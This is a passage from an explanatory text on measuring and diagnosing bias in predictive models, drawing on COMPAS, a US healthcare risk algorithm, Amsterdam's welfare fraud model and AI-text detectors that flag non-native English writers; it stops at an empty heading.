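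### Effects that cancel out

Equal rates can hide a bias when effects work in opposite directions. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives the example of an invented system that decides which teachers to fire. It fires 5.8% of teachers whose classes started the year at a low level and the same share of those whose classes started at a high level. Half of the teachers work in each type of neighbourhood.

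| Neighbourhood | Classes that start at a low level | Fired, low-level class | Fired, high-level class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 80% | 1% | 2% |
| High-income | 20% | 25% | 6.75% |

Neighbourhood is a confounder because it affects both class level and the firing decision. If the teachers with low-level classes had taught high-level classes in the same neighbourhoods, the system would have fired 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6.75% = 2.95% of them. By the formula, a low-level class has a direct effect of 2.85 percentage points. The spurious effect is −2.85 points, which cancels the direct effect. It is negative because most of these teachers work in low-income neighbourhoods, where the system fires few people.

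In *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis*, Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues (2024) studied US census records and 466,566 home loans from Washington State, and found some cancelling between effects. The table shows how many percentage points each effect contributed to the gap.

| Outcome and groups | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000, White minus non-White | 10.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
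| Loan approval, White minus non-White | 4.1 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Loan approval, non-Asian minus Asian | 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The estimated direct effect is 3 points against Asian applicants, even though their approval rate was about the same as everyone else's. This isn't enough to show that lenders responded to race, because a direct effect is whatever the recorded mediators and confounders leave unexplained. The only mediators in the loan analysis were income and loan size. If credit histories also differed between the groups, the method could count their influence as direct.

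### Counterfactual error rates

ProPublica's main complaint about COMPAS concerned errors, and a formula for decisions can't explain a gap in error rates. Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, adapt the method by comparing people who have the same true outcome. For defendants who did not reoffend, they ask three questions:

- How would a White defendant's prediction change if the classifier took the defendant to be Black and everything else stayed the same? This gives the direct error rate.
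- How would it change if the defendant had the prior convictions they would have had as a Black defendant who did not reoffend? This gives the indirect error rate.
- How would predictions for the two groups differ if everyone in both were White and did not reoffend? This gives the spurious error rate.

With a₀ for White defendants, a₁ for Black defendants and y for the true outcome, the gap in false positive rates is:

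ER(a₀, a₁ | y) = ERd(a₀, a₁ | a₀, y) − ERi(a₁, a₀ | a₀, y) − ERs(a₁, a₀ | y)

This version starts from a₀, so the spurious term is also a change in the reverse direction and has a minus sign.

Suppose a medical screening model wrongly flags healthy people with probability 0.05, plus 0.05 for members of a₁, plus 0.3 for anyone with a cough. Among healthy people, 10% of a₀ and 30% of a₁ have a cough, because members of a₁ more often end up in dusty jobs. The false positive rate is 0.08 for a₀ and 0.19 for a₁. Of the 0.11 gap, 0.05 is direct and 0.06 is indirect, through coughs.

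Narrowing an error gap can increase the direct effect. In a simulation, Zhang and Bareinboim trained a classifier whose false positive rate was 47.6 points lower in one group, even though the direct effect alone raised that group's rate by 38.1 points. A second classifier, trained to halve the gap, had the same accuracy (90.4%), but its direct effect grew to 62.0 points. Limiting each of the three effects separately also halved the gap, but reduced the direct effect to 19.1 points, with an accuracy of 90.1%.

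Comparing people with the same true outcome makes estimation harder if the mediators help cause that outcome. A defendant with many prior convictions who doesn't reoffend may have had some unrecorded advantage, such as a steady job. Selecting people who did not reoffend therefore creates new associations among the causes of reoffending. The screening example avoids this problem because coughing is a symptom of the illness, not a cause.

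For this reason, Zhang and Bareinboim estimated direct error rates in the COMPAS data only for classifiers that ignored prior convictions. They reduced the direct effect to almost zero in one of these classifiers, which had an accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 74.6% for an unrestricted classifier that used prior convictions. An auditor who can run a classifier can measure the direct term more easily with a matched-pair test. She takes each White defendant who did not reoffend, changes only the race in the input, and sees how the false positive rate changes. This test doesn't require a causal diagram, but there is no similarly easy way to measure the indirect and spurious terms.

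### Which paths are acceptable

Courts in the US and the EU also distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of their group, from disparate impact, which means that a practice that looks neutral puts a group at a disadvantage. An employer may be able to defend such a practice as a business necessity, for example because a qualification is relevant to the job. Plečko and Bareinboim link disparate treatment to direct effects and disparate impact to indirect and spurious ones. In these terms, an employer who claims business necessity is claiming that a particular path is acceptable.

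In the lending example with age, the unacceptable part of the gap depends on which paths people accept.

| Accepted paths | Unacceptable part of the gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.27 |
| Qualification | 0.15 |
| Qualification and age | 0.10 |

We can calculate the effects with the formula, but choosing a row is a moral or legal decision, so two people can agree on all the effects and still disagree about whether the lender is fair.

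Admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are the standard real example. Makhlouf and colleagues recount that the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants in 1973, but that men and women were admitted at about the same rate within each department. Women more often applied to departments that rejected most of their applicants. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, calls this effect of gender through department choice "not unfair". But someone might reasonably object to the effect if social pressure steers women away from some subjects, as Plečko and Bareinboim suppose in a simplified model of the case.

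Even along an accepted path, a model can exaggerate the effect of group membership. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) propose that group membership should have no effect on the prediction along paths that society rejects, and that along accepted paths its effect on the prediction should equal its effect on the real outcome. For example, if differences in qualifications raise the repayment rate in a₁ by 5 percentage points, a model that predicts a 12-point difference through this path overstates the effect.

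If society accepts no paths, this rule leads to equal rates of positive predictions. If it accepts every path, the rule leads to predictive parity, the measure that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. A model can't satisfy both unless the outcome is unrelated to group membership, but it can follow the rule when society accepts any selection of paths between none and all. The rule depends on accurate records of the real outcome, but arrests, for example, are an imperfect record of crime.

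### Assumptions behind the estimates

The formula holds in any causal model, but the terms describe events that never happened, so estimating them from records requires assumptions. If the diagram is right and the records include all the mediators and confounders, the results of Zhang and Bareinboim give:

direct part = Σ [P(y | a₁, w, z) − P(y | a₀, w, z)] × P(w | a₀, z) × P(z | a₁)

indirect part = Σ P(y | a₁, w, z) × [P(w | a₁, z) − P(w | a₀, z)] × P(z | a₁)

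spurious part = Σ P(y | a₀, w, z) × P(w | a₀, z) × [P(z | a₁) − P(z | a₀)]

The sums run over every combination of mediator values w and confounder values z. The direct part compares people from the two groups who have the same mediators and confounders. The indirect part compares mediators between the two groups among people with the same confounders, and the spurious part compares confounders between the two groups. The indirect part here already has its sign reversed, so the three parts add up to the gap.

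These calculations assume that no unrecorded factor affects any two of group membership, the mediators and the decision. They also assume that group membership doesn't affect the confounders, and that both groups contain people with each relevant combination of values. Plečko and Bareinboim explain that a diagram's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, which rule out effects that an arrow would only allow for. Some scholars object to treating race or sex as something that could change while the rest of a person's life stayed the same.

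An unrecorded factor could mislead an analysis of the Berkeley admissions data. *Fair Enough?* (2023) infers from the similar admission rates for men and women within departments that admissions committees did not discriminate directly. But if the women who applied to the most selective departments had stronger records than the men who did, equal admission rates would hide direct discrimination against those women.

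Different causal models can also produce the same gap. Plečko and Bareinboim describe two in which men are 14 percentage points more likely to be admitted to a university. In the first, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, while the rest apply to arts departments, which admit 10%, so the gap is entirely indirect. In the second, every department admits 24% of men and 10% of women, so the gap is entirely direct. Admission rates for each department would show which model was right.

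Other disagreements are harder to settle with data. Kohankhaki and colleagues treated marital status as a confounder in the census records, which is right only if race doesn't affect whether people marry. If it does, for instance through job prospects, marital status is a mediator, and some of the 5.7 points they counted as spurious may be an indirect effect of race. The records would look the same whether marital status was a confounder or a mediator.

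### When only bounds are available

If an important confounder is missing from the records, an auditor may still be able to work out a range for each effect, which is called partial identification. In the lending example without age, the approval rates are 0.54 in a₁ and 0.32 in a₀. If there could be unrecorded confounders, the auditor doesn't know what share of a₁ would have got loans as members of a₀, and it could be anything from 0 to 1. The direct and indirect parts together equal 0.54 minus that share, so they could be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.54. The spurious part is 0.22 minus their sum. If the auditor assumes that belonging to a₁ never causes anyone to be refused a loan, the unknown share can't exceed 0.54, and the range for the direct and indirect parts together shrinks to between 0 and 0.54.

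Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, developed a procedure for finding such ranges:

1. An algorithm finds the causal diagrams that are compatible with the data, and the analyst discards any that contradict background knowledge, such as a diagram in which criminal charges affect age.
2. For each remaining diagram, the procedure generates thousands of causal models that fit the data. Each model specifies how common the unrecorded causes are and how every variable responds to its causes.
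3. The procedure calculates the effect in each model and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number of values is enough to represent unrecorded causes of any kind, so the procedure can handle them. For example, 17 values are enough when four yes-or-no variables share unrecorded causes. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

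They then applied the procedure to COMPAS scores above 5. The table gives the contributions to each gap in percentage points.

| Groups | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus all others | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Over 30 minus under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Men minus women | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The results for age suggest that being over 30 directly lowers the chance of a high score, though the effect could be small or very large. For sex, the ranges are too wide to show whether the gap is indirect or spurious.

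The range for race looks precise only because the whole gap is spurious in the diagram. Race has no causal path to the score there, and unrecorded factors such as postcode link the two. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by assumption, and the range for the spurious effect reflects only statistical uncertainty about the observed gap. Rho and colleagues describe the spurious effect as the change in a person's chance of a high score if they had been African-American, but in their diagram, changing a person's race would not change that chance.

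By contrast, the COMPAS diagram in *Causal Fairness Analysis* allows race to affect a defendant's prior offences and the score itself, so the same gap could be partly direct or indirect. The procedure can combine results from several diagrams, but Rho and colleagues used only one for each attribute, so their ranges leave out any uncertainty about the diagram.

The ranges also depend on how much weight the procedure gives to different models that fit the data equally well. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest results to approximate the worst case. More records of the same kind would reduce statistical uncertainty but couldn't show which of these models is correct. Recording a missing confounder, such as each defendant's postcode, could narrow the ranges further.

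## How data, labels and training produce group errors

A model may be less accurate for one group than another for several reasons, which need different fixes. The training data may include too few people from a group, or features that are less informative about that group. The labels may be wrong, or the model may predict something other than what its users care about. The model may also rely on a shortcut, or its users may apply it to people unlike those in its training data. A causal diagram can show how group membership affects people's records and a model's decisions, but it doesn't explain these differences in accuracy.

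### Model bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into three parts. Their definitions use a typical prediction for each person. This is the average prediction we would get by training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of the same size, or the majority vote if the answer is yes or no.

- **Noise** is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the recorded features.
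- **Model bias** is the error of the typical prediction compared with the best possible one. Chen and colleagues call this simply "bias", but it is much narrower than systematic bias.
- **Variance** measures how far individual models stray from the typical prediction.

For squared errors, the three parts add up to the group's total error, so the gap between groups A and B is:

error gap = (noise in B − noise in A) + (model bias in B − model bias in A) + (variance in B − variance in A)

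Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict how many days patients will stay. Its records don't mention whether patients have someone to look after them at home, which affects the length of stay more in group B than in group A. The model assumes that stays lengthen steadily with age, which is true in A but not in B. The hospital also has fewer patients from B.

| Source of squared error | Group A | Group B | Difference | Remedy |
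|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Record more about patients |
| Model bias | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Collect more training examples |
| Total | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | |

Unlimited data from both groups would remove only 0.5 of this gap, because the records would still omit home care and the model would still assume a steady rise with age.

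Yes-or-no predictions need a slightly different formula. If the typical prediction for someone isn't the best one, a model that departs from it must give the best one, because there are only two options. Variance reduces the error in these cases, so the formula subtracts it. The formula also adjusts the weight on noise.

Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, equalising their errors requires either new information or more bias or variance in the model. Many methods for equalising error rates therefore work by making predictions worse for one group. Chen and colleagues consider this hard to justify in medicine, especially when a method deliberately randomises some predictions.

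An auditor can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data. Noise and model bias are harder to separate because nobody knows the best possible prediction. But the noise is the same for any two models that use the same features, so comparing the models can still reveal a difference in model bias.

A learning curve can help to predict whether more data would narrow a gap. The auditor trains the model on samples of increasing size n and fits a curve to each group's error:

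error = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the sample grows. δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, so the difference in δ between the groups is the gap that more data can't remove.

### What more data could fix

Chen and colleagues tried these methods on US census records of 32,561 people, using a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. The model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. It wrongly predicted a high income for 3% of the women and 11% of the men who did not earn that much.

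Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people narrowed the gap in false negative rates by 40%. The learning curves suggested that unlimited data would shrink this gap to about 4 percentage points. They also suggested that the gap in false positive rates would stay at about 8 points, however much data of the same kind was added.

One method estimated the noise at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, which suggests that men's incomes were harder to predict from the recorded features. But another method estimated it at 0.1–4% for men and 0.1–2.7% for women. The two methods' ranges don't overlap, so these estimates are a poor basis for deciding how much of the gap is noise.

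To find out what else to record, Chen and colleagues looked for groups in which the gap was especially large. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. The researchers suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, since the current one may explain men's salaries better than women's.

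A small group can have the lowest error. In a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients, Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Death rates didn't explain the differences either, because Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates but very different errors. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

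The strongest evidence for collecting more data came from a model that predicted book ratings from the text of reviews. Its squared error was 0.36 for books by women and 0.22 for books by men. Extrapolating from smaller samples, the researchers estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate the gap.

### When a model meets new people

Learning curves apply only when new data resemble the old. But a model may be used on a different mix of people, or the same features may be associated with different outcomes. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separates the effects of these two changes on performance, then divides each effect among individual variables.

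In the earlier lending example, a model was 80% accurate on thin credit files in both districts, but its overall accuracy was 92% in West and 83% in East, where thin files are more common. Suppose instead that the lender trained the model in West and it is only 70% accurate on thin files in East, which lowers its overall accuracy there to 75%. The larger share of thin files in East accounts for 9 points of the 17-point drop from West, and the change in how files relate to repayment accounts for the other 8.

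Feng and colleagues also separate baseline variables, such as age and sex, from other features, such as diagnoses. Let L(b, f, y) be the model's average error. Each letter is 0 if that part of the data follows the old population and 1 if it follows the new one: b for the baseline variables, f for the other features given the baseline, and y for the outcomes given both. Then:

L(1,1,1) − L(0,0,0) = [L(1,0,0) − L(0,0,0)] + [L(1,1,0) − L(1,0,0)] + [L(1,1,1) − L(1,1,0)]

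The three brackets give the effects of changing the baseline variables, the other features and the outcomes. The size of each effect depends on the order of the changes. In the lending example, changing the outcomes first would lower accuracy from 92% to 90%, so the change in outcomes would account for only 2 points of the drop and the change in applicants for 15.

The next step is to divide the effects of the other features and the outcomes among individual variables. For any set of variables S, the method estimates how the model's error would have changed if only those variables had shifted. It then scores how well this matches the full change across different kinds of people:

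score of S = 1 − average of (full change − change from S alone)² / average of (full change)²

The score is 1 if S reproduces the full change for everyone. Each variable's Shapley value is its average contribution to the score. In a simulation where only one variable had really shifted, this method correctly ranked that variable above a second one that depended on it. Three older methods ranked the second variable higher. But without a known causal diagram, the method requires an assumption about what a shift in only some of the variables would look like.

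Feng and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general but 53% for those with heart failure. Nearly every variable had a different average in the two groups, so comparing averages gave little idea of what to fix. The decomposition attributed most of the drop to differences in the patients' features, especially two diagnoses related to drugs and mental health. The hospital's doctors found this plausible, since more than 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. Retraining on similar patients might help, but if the difference comes from how staff record diagnoses, the hospital may need to change its record-keeping.

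A model that predicted who had public health insurance was 84% accurate in Nebraska but 66% accurate in Louisiana. Most of the drop came from a change in how the features related to having public insurance, and annual income contributed the most. The researchers suggest that the cost of living may explain this, but different rules on who qualifies for public insurance could have the same effect.

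### Predicting cost instead of need

Both decompositions treat the recorded outcome as the right thing to predict. If it isn't, a model can have small errors in every group and still be badly biased.

US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital to study one widely used algorithm. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

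The algorithm did not use race, but at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

To estimate how this affected who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair to swap were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ranking everyone by illness would give a different share, because the simulation did not move sicker White patients up from below the threshold.

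The disparity arose because the algorithm's prediction target was patients' medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower per year than those of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score as a White patient, and predicting costs more accurately would not have changed this.

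All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to reach a doctor because of transport, work or childcare. Trust and the way doctors treat Black patients may also matter. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor.

The researchers then tested their explanation by training new models in the same way on different targets. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when the target was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients: its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, down from 16.5%. Since the models differed only in their target, these results are strong evidence that the choice of target affected who qualified.

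Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions at each score would have raised this to 26.9%.

The manufacturer found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer and the researchers then worked on a target that combined cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure (84% according to HealthExec). Checking a target may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that could identify the least biased target in the same case from a sample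 of 1,024 patients, half Black and half White.

### When more information makes predictions worse

Recording more information about people reduces noise, but it can make a model's predictions worse when the label is a poor measure of the true outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) explains why, using the example of arrests as a measure of crime.

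Adding neighbourhood to a model can make it predict arrests more accurately but rank people wrongly for crime. Suppose people in two areas, North and South, commit an average of six offences each over some period, and police make an arrest for half of the offences in North and a quarter of those in South. One person from each area has two arrests, which suggests about four offences for the person in North and eight for the person in South. Arrests are an imperfect guide, so a sensible estimate might be halfway between these numbers and the average of six, which gives five offences in North and seven in South. If both people carry on as before, the person in North will commit fewer offences but can expect more arrests, 2.5 compared with 1.75. A model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will therefore give the person in North the higher score.

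It is generally better to leave out a feature if, among people who are alike in the model's other features, it makes the recorded outcome more likely but the true outcome less likely, or the reverse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this for models whose predictions change linearly with the feature. If the label differs from the truth only by random error, extra information generally helps.

Applying the rule requires knowing something about the true outcome. The researchers used real data on 25,918 felony cases but had to simulate who reoffended. Leaving out neighbourhood improved the predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, but made them worse if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data aren't enough to determine which assumption is right.

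Health data allow a better test because they include illness as well as cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital data from Obermeyer and colleagues to train two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details such as race. The model with fewer features found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, and it selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

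Some features predict a recorded illness mainly because they reflect how often people see a doctor. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) describes a stroke model that relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. None of these is relevant to stroke, but they are signs of heavy healthcare use. Relying on them could make the model less accurate for people who rarely seek care.

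### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam ran into several of these problems when it built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city had tried hard to make it fair. The model used 15 features, such as assets and past benefits, and excluded gender, nationality and age. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, and they published their findings in 2025.

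The city wanted wrongful investigations to fall equally on different groups, so it measured the share of applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
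| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among people who needed no investigation, they were 70% more likely. The city's measure gave a smaller gap because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, so the model could wrongly flag only a smaller share of them.

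The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center. The city's caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. So the model, which learned from about 3,400 past investigations, did not simply copy the caseworkers' pattern of errors. The city admitted that deciding which cases deserved investigation was partly subjective, so the labels could still have been biased.

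The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data. In a simplified example, 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants have the label "investigation worthy". Giving each of the 60 a weight of 5/6 and each of the 40 a weight of 5/4 makes both sets count as 50. The applicants without the label are weighted to count as 50 in each group too. Nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so features that act as proxies for nationality are less useful for predicting the label.

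In tests on past applications, reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's measure. But the gap in how often flags were wrong grew. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

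When the city tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023, the bias had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The city gave a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting fewer false positives and apparently better performance than the old method, though its analysis of bias was inconclusive. In November 2023, the city stopped the project because it could not rule out discrimination, and went back to relying on caseworkers despite the biases it had found in their decisions.

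The training data may explain why the model flagged so many people. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the flags. However, the imbalance doesn't obviously explain why the bias reversed. The mix of applicants might have changed, or the same features might have been associated with different outcomes. With so few applications, some of the reversal could also be chance. Feng and colleagues' method could help distinguish between these explanations, but it needs individual records, which privacy law prevented the city from sharing with the journalists.

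### Faults in the system and inequality in society

Some biases come from how people build a system, while others reflect real inequalities. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that developers can fix the first kind within the system, but the second requires action in society. The paper uses Paola Lopez's scheme for classifying bias in data. A bias is societal if the data don't differ systematically from reality, socio-technical if they differ because of structural inequality, and technical if they differ for other reasons.

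Lopez applied the scheme to an algorithm that Austria's public employment service designed to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. Using data from before the Covid pandemic to predict chances after it would be a technical bias. Recording only two genders, when Austrian law recognises others, is a socio-technical bias. The lower predicted chances of women, older people and non-EU citizens are a societal bias if these groups do have more trouble finding work.

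Even when a bias comes from society, a system's designers can choose how to use its predictions. The Austrian service planned to support only people with medium chances, because it judged that those with high chances didn't need help and those with low chances wouldn't benefit enough. It could have used the same predictions to direct more help to people with low chances. Lopez suggests that the predictions could also draw attention to inequality in the labour market.

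The healthcare algorithm involved both kinds of bias. Its data correctly recorded that hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients, which is a societal inequality. Treating that spending as a measure of need was a fault in the system. Changing the target let more Black patients into the programme but did not directly address the barriers that had kept spending on them low. Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two kinds is not always clear.

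In Amsterdam, nobody established which kind of bias the original model had. Judging from the figures, about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants needed investigation. If non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were harder for them to understand, clearer forms and help with applications might reduce the difference. But if investigators judged the same mistakes more harshly in non-Dutch applicants, the city needed better labels. Attributions would look much the same in both cases, so to tell which explanation was right, the city would have had to re-examine a sample of applications without showing reviewers the applicants' nationalities.

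## When a bias counts as causally understood

Journalists measured the disparities in Amsterdam's welfare model in several ways, but nobody could say how much smaller they would have been with clearer forms or different investigators. The philosopher James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation requires this kind of information, because explaining an outcome means saying how it would have differed if its causes had been different. This influential view is called interventionism because it defines a cause by what would happen if someone intervened to change it and left everything else alone.

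### Four tests of a causal account

In the earlier lending example, the model rejected 40% of applicants with thin credit files and 10% of everyone else. An account that traces the gap between the two districts to these files amounts to an equation:

gap in rejection rates = 0.30 × (share of thin files in East − share of thin files in West)

With shares of 80% and 20%, the equation gives a gap of 18 percentage points, which matches the observed gap. It also predicts the gap in situations nobody has observed. If a new bank branch cut the share of thin files in East to 50%, the gap should fall to 9 points. Predictions this specific can turn out to be wrong, which suggests four tests for any causal account of a bias.

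1. **It predicts errors on new cases.** Next year's applicants should show the gap that their credit files imply. An account that someone fitted to one set of errors may only describe those errors, like the slice of undetected trains in snow.
2. **Changing the named cause changes the bias by the predicted amount.** Prediction alone is not enough, because a mere correlate of the cause can also predict well. If the share of thin files in East falls to 50% but the gap only falls to 15 points, something else must be contributing.
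3. **It rules out rival causes.** If a debt-advice centre opened in the same month as the bank branch, either could have narrowed the gap.
4. **It states its scope.** A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it, but only up to a point. The lending equation holds for this particular model, and a model retrained without credit files might find another proxy.

An account can pass these tests to different degrees, correctly predicting only the direction of a change, its rough size, or its exact size under many conditions. The account of the US healthcare algorithm does fairly well. Changing only the target had a large effect, and the same bias appeared in national data, but Obermeyer and colleagues had not predicted the size of the effect in advance.

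### Explanations at different levels

People who disagree about whether a bias comes from the data, the model or society may be answering different questions. A causal explanation compares what happened with some alternative, so the answer to "Why did the model reject her?" depends on whether the alternative is an applicant with more credit history or a model with different training. The table gives possible answers for the lending example.

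| Level | Question | Possible answer | Change that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Why did the model reject this applicant and accept her neighbour? | Her credit file is thin | Add past loans to her file |
| Network | Why does a thin file lead this network to reject someone? | A signal for credit history lowers the score | Edit the signal |
| Training data | Why did training produce a model that penalises thin files? | Past borrowers with thin files defaulted more often | Retrain on different records |
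| Society | Why do more people in East have thin files? | East has no bank branch | Open a branch |

All four answers can be true. Explanations compete only if they answer the same question, as the missing branch and the landlords' credit checks do. But explanations at different levels must still be consistent with each other. If the answer about training data is right, a model trained on different records should react less to a thin file.

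The most useful explanation depends on what the person using it can change. The applicant can take out a small loan and repay it, the lender can retrain the model, and the town can try to attract a bank. Showing that the thin credit files come from a lack of banks doesn't settle whether the lender should rely on them.

### Why AI detectors flagged non-native writers

Many schools and universities use AI-text detectors to check whether students wrote their own work. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven of these detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.2% of the American ones.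 Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

The researchers' explanation was predictable wording. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity summarises how surprising the model finds a whole text:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log P(word i | earlier words) ]

N is the number of words (in practice, models use fragments of words). If the model gives every word a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, and if the probability is 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Text from language models tends to have low perplexity, so some detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. People who are still learning English may also stick to common words. The 18 essays that all the detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

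Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, and to simplify those in the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them.

| Essays | Flagged before rewriting | Flagged after rewriting | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL, with more native-sounding words | 61.2% | 11.8% | Rose |
| American, with simpler words | 5.2% | 56.7% | Fell |

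The result for the American essays is weaker evidence than it looks because ChatGPT had written part of the new versions, so a detector that flagged them wasn't clearly wrong. The same fact makes the TOEFL result stronger. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after rewriting, even though those essays now also contained ChatGPT's words. The detectors must have been responding to something about the writing other than whether a person produced it.

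It is less clear what that something was, because ChatGPT may have changed the grammar and sentence structure along with the vocabulary, and any of these could affect both perplexity and a detector's score. The two sets of writers also differed in age and task. The account gives only the direction of the effect, since Liang and colleagues did not predict how much a given rise in perplexity should reduce false positives.

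The researchers described their samples as small and noted that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, an older language model. But they found that the difference in wording extends beyond TOEFL. Among 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline came before ChatGPT's release, abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even after controlling for review scores.

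### What later studies found

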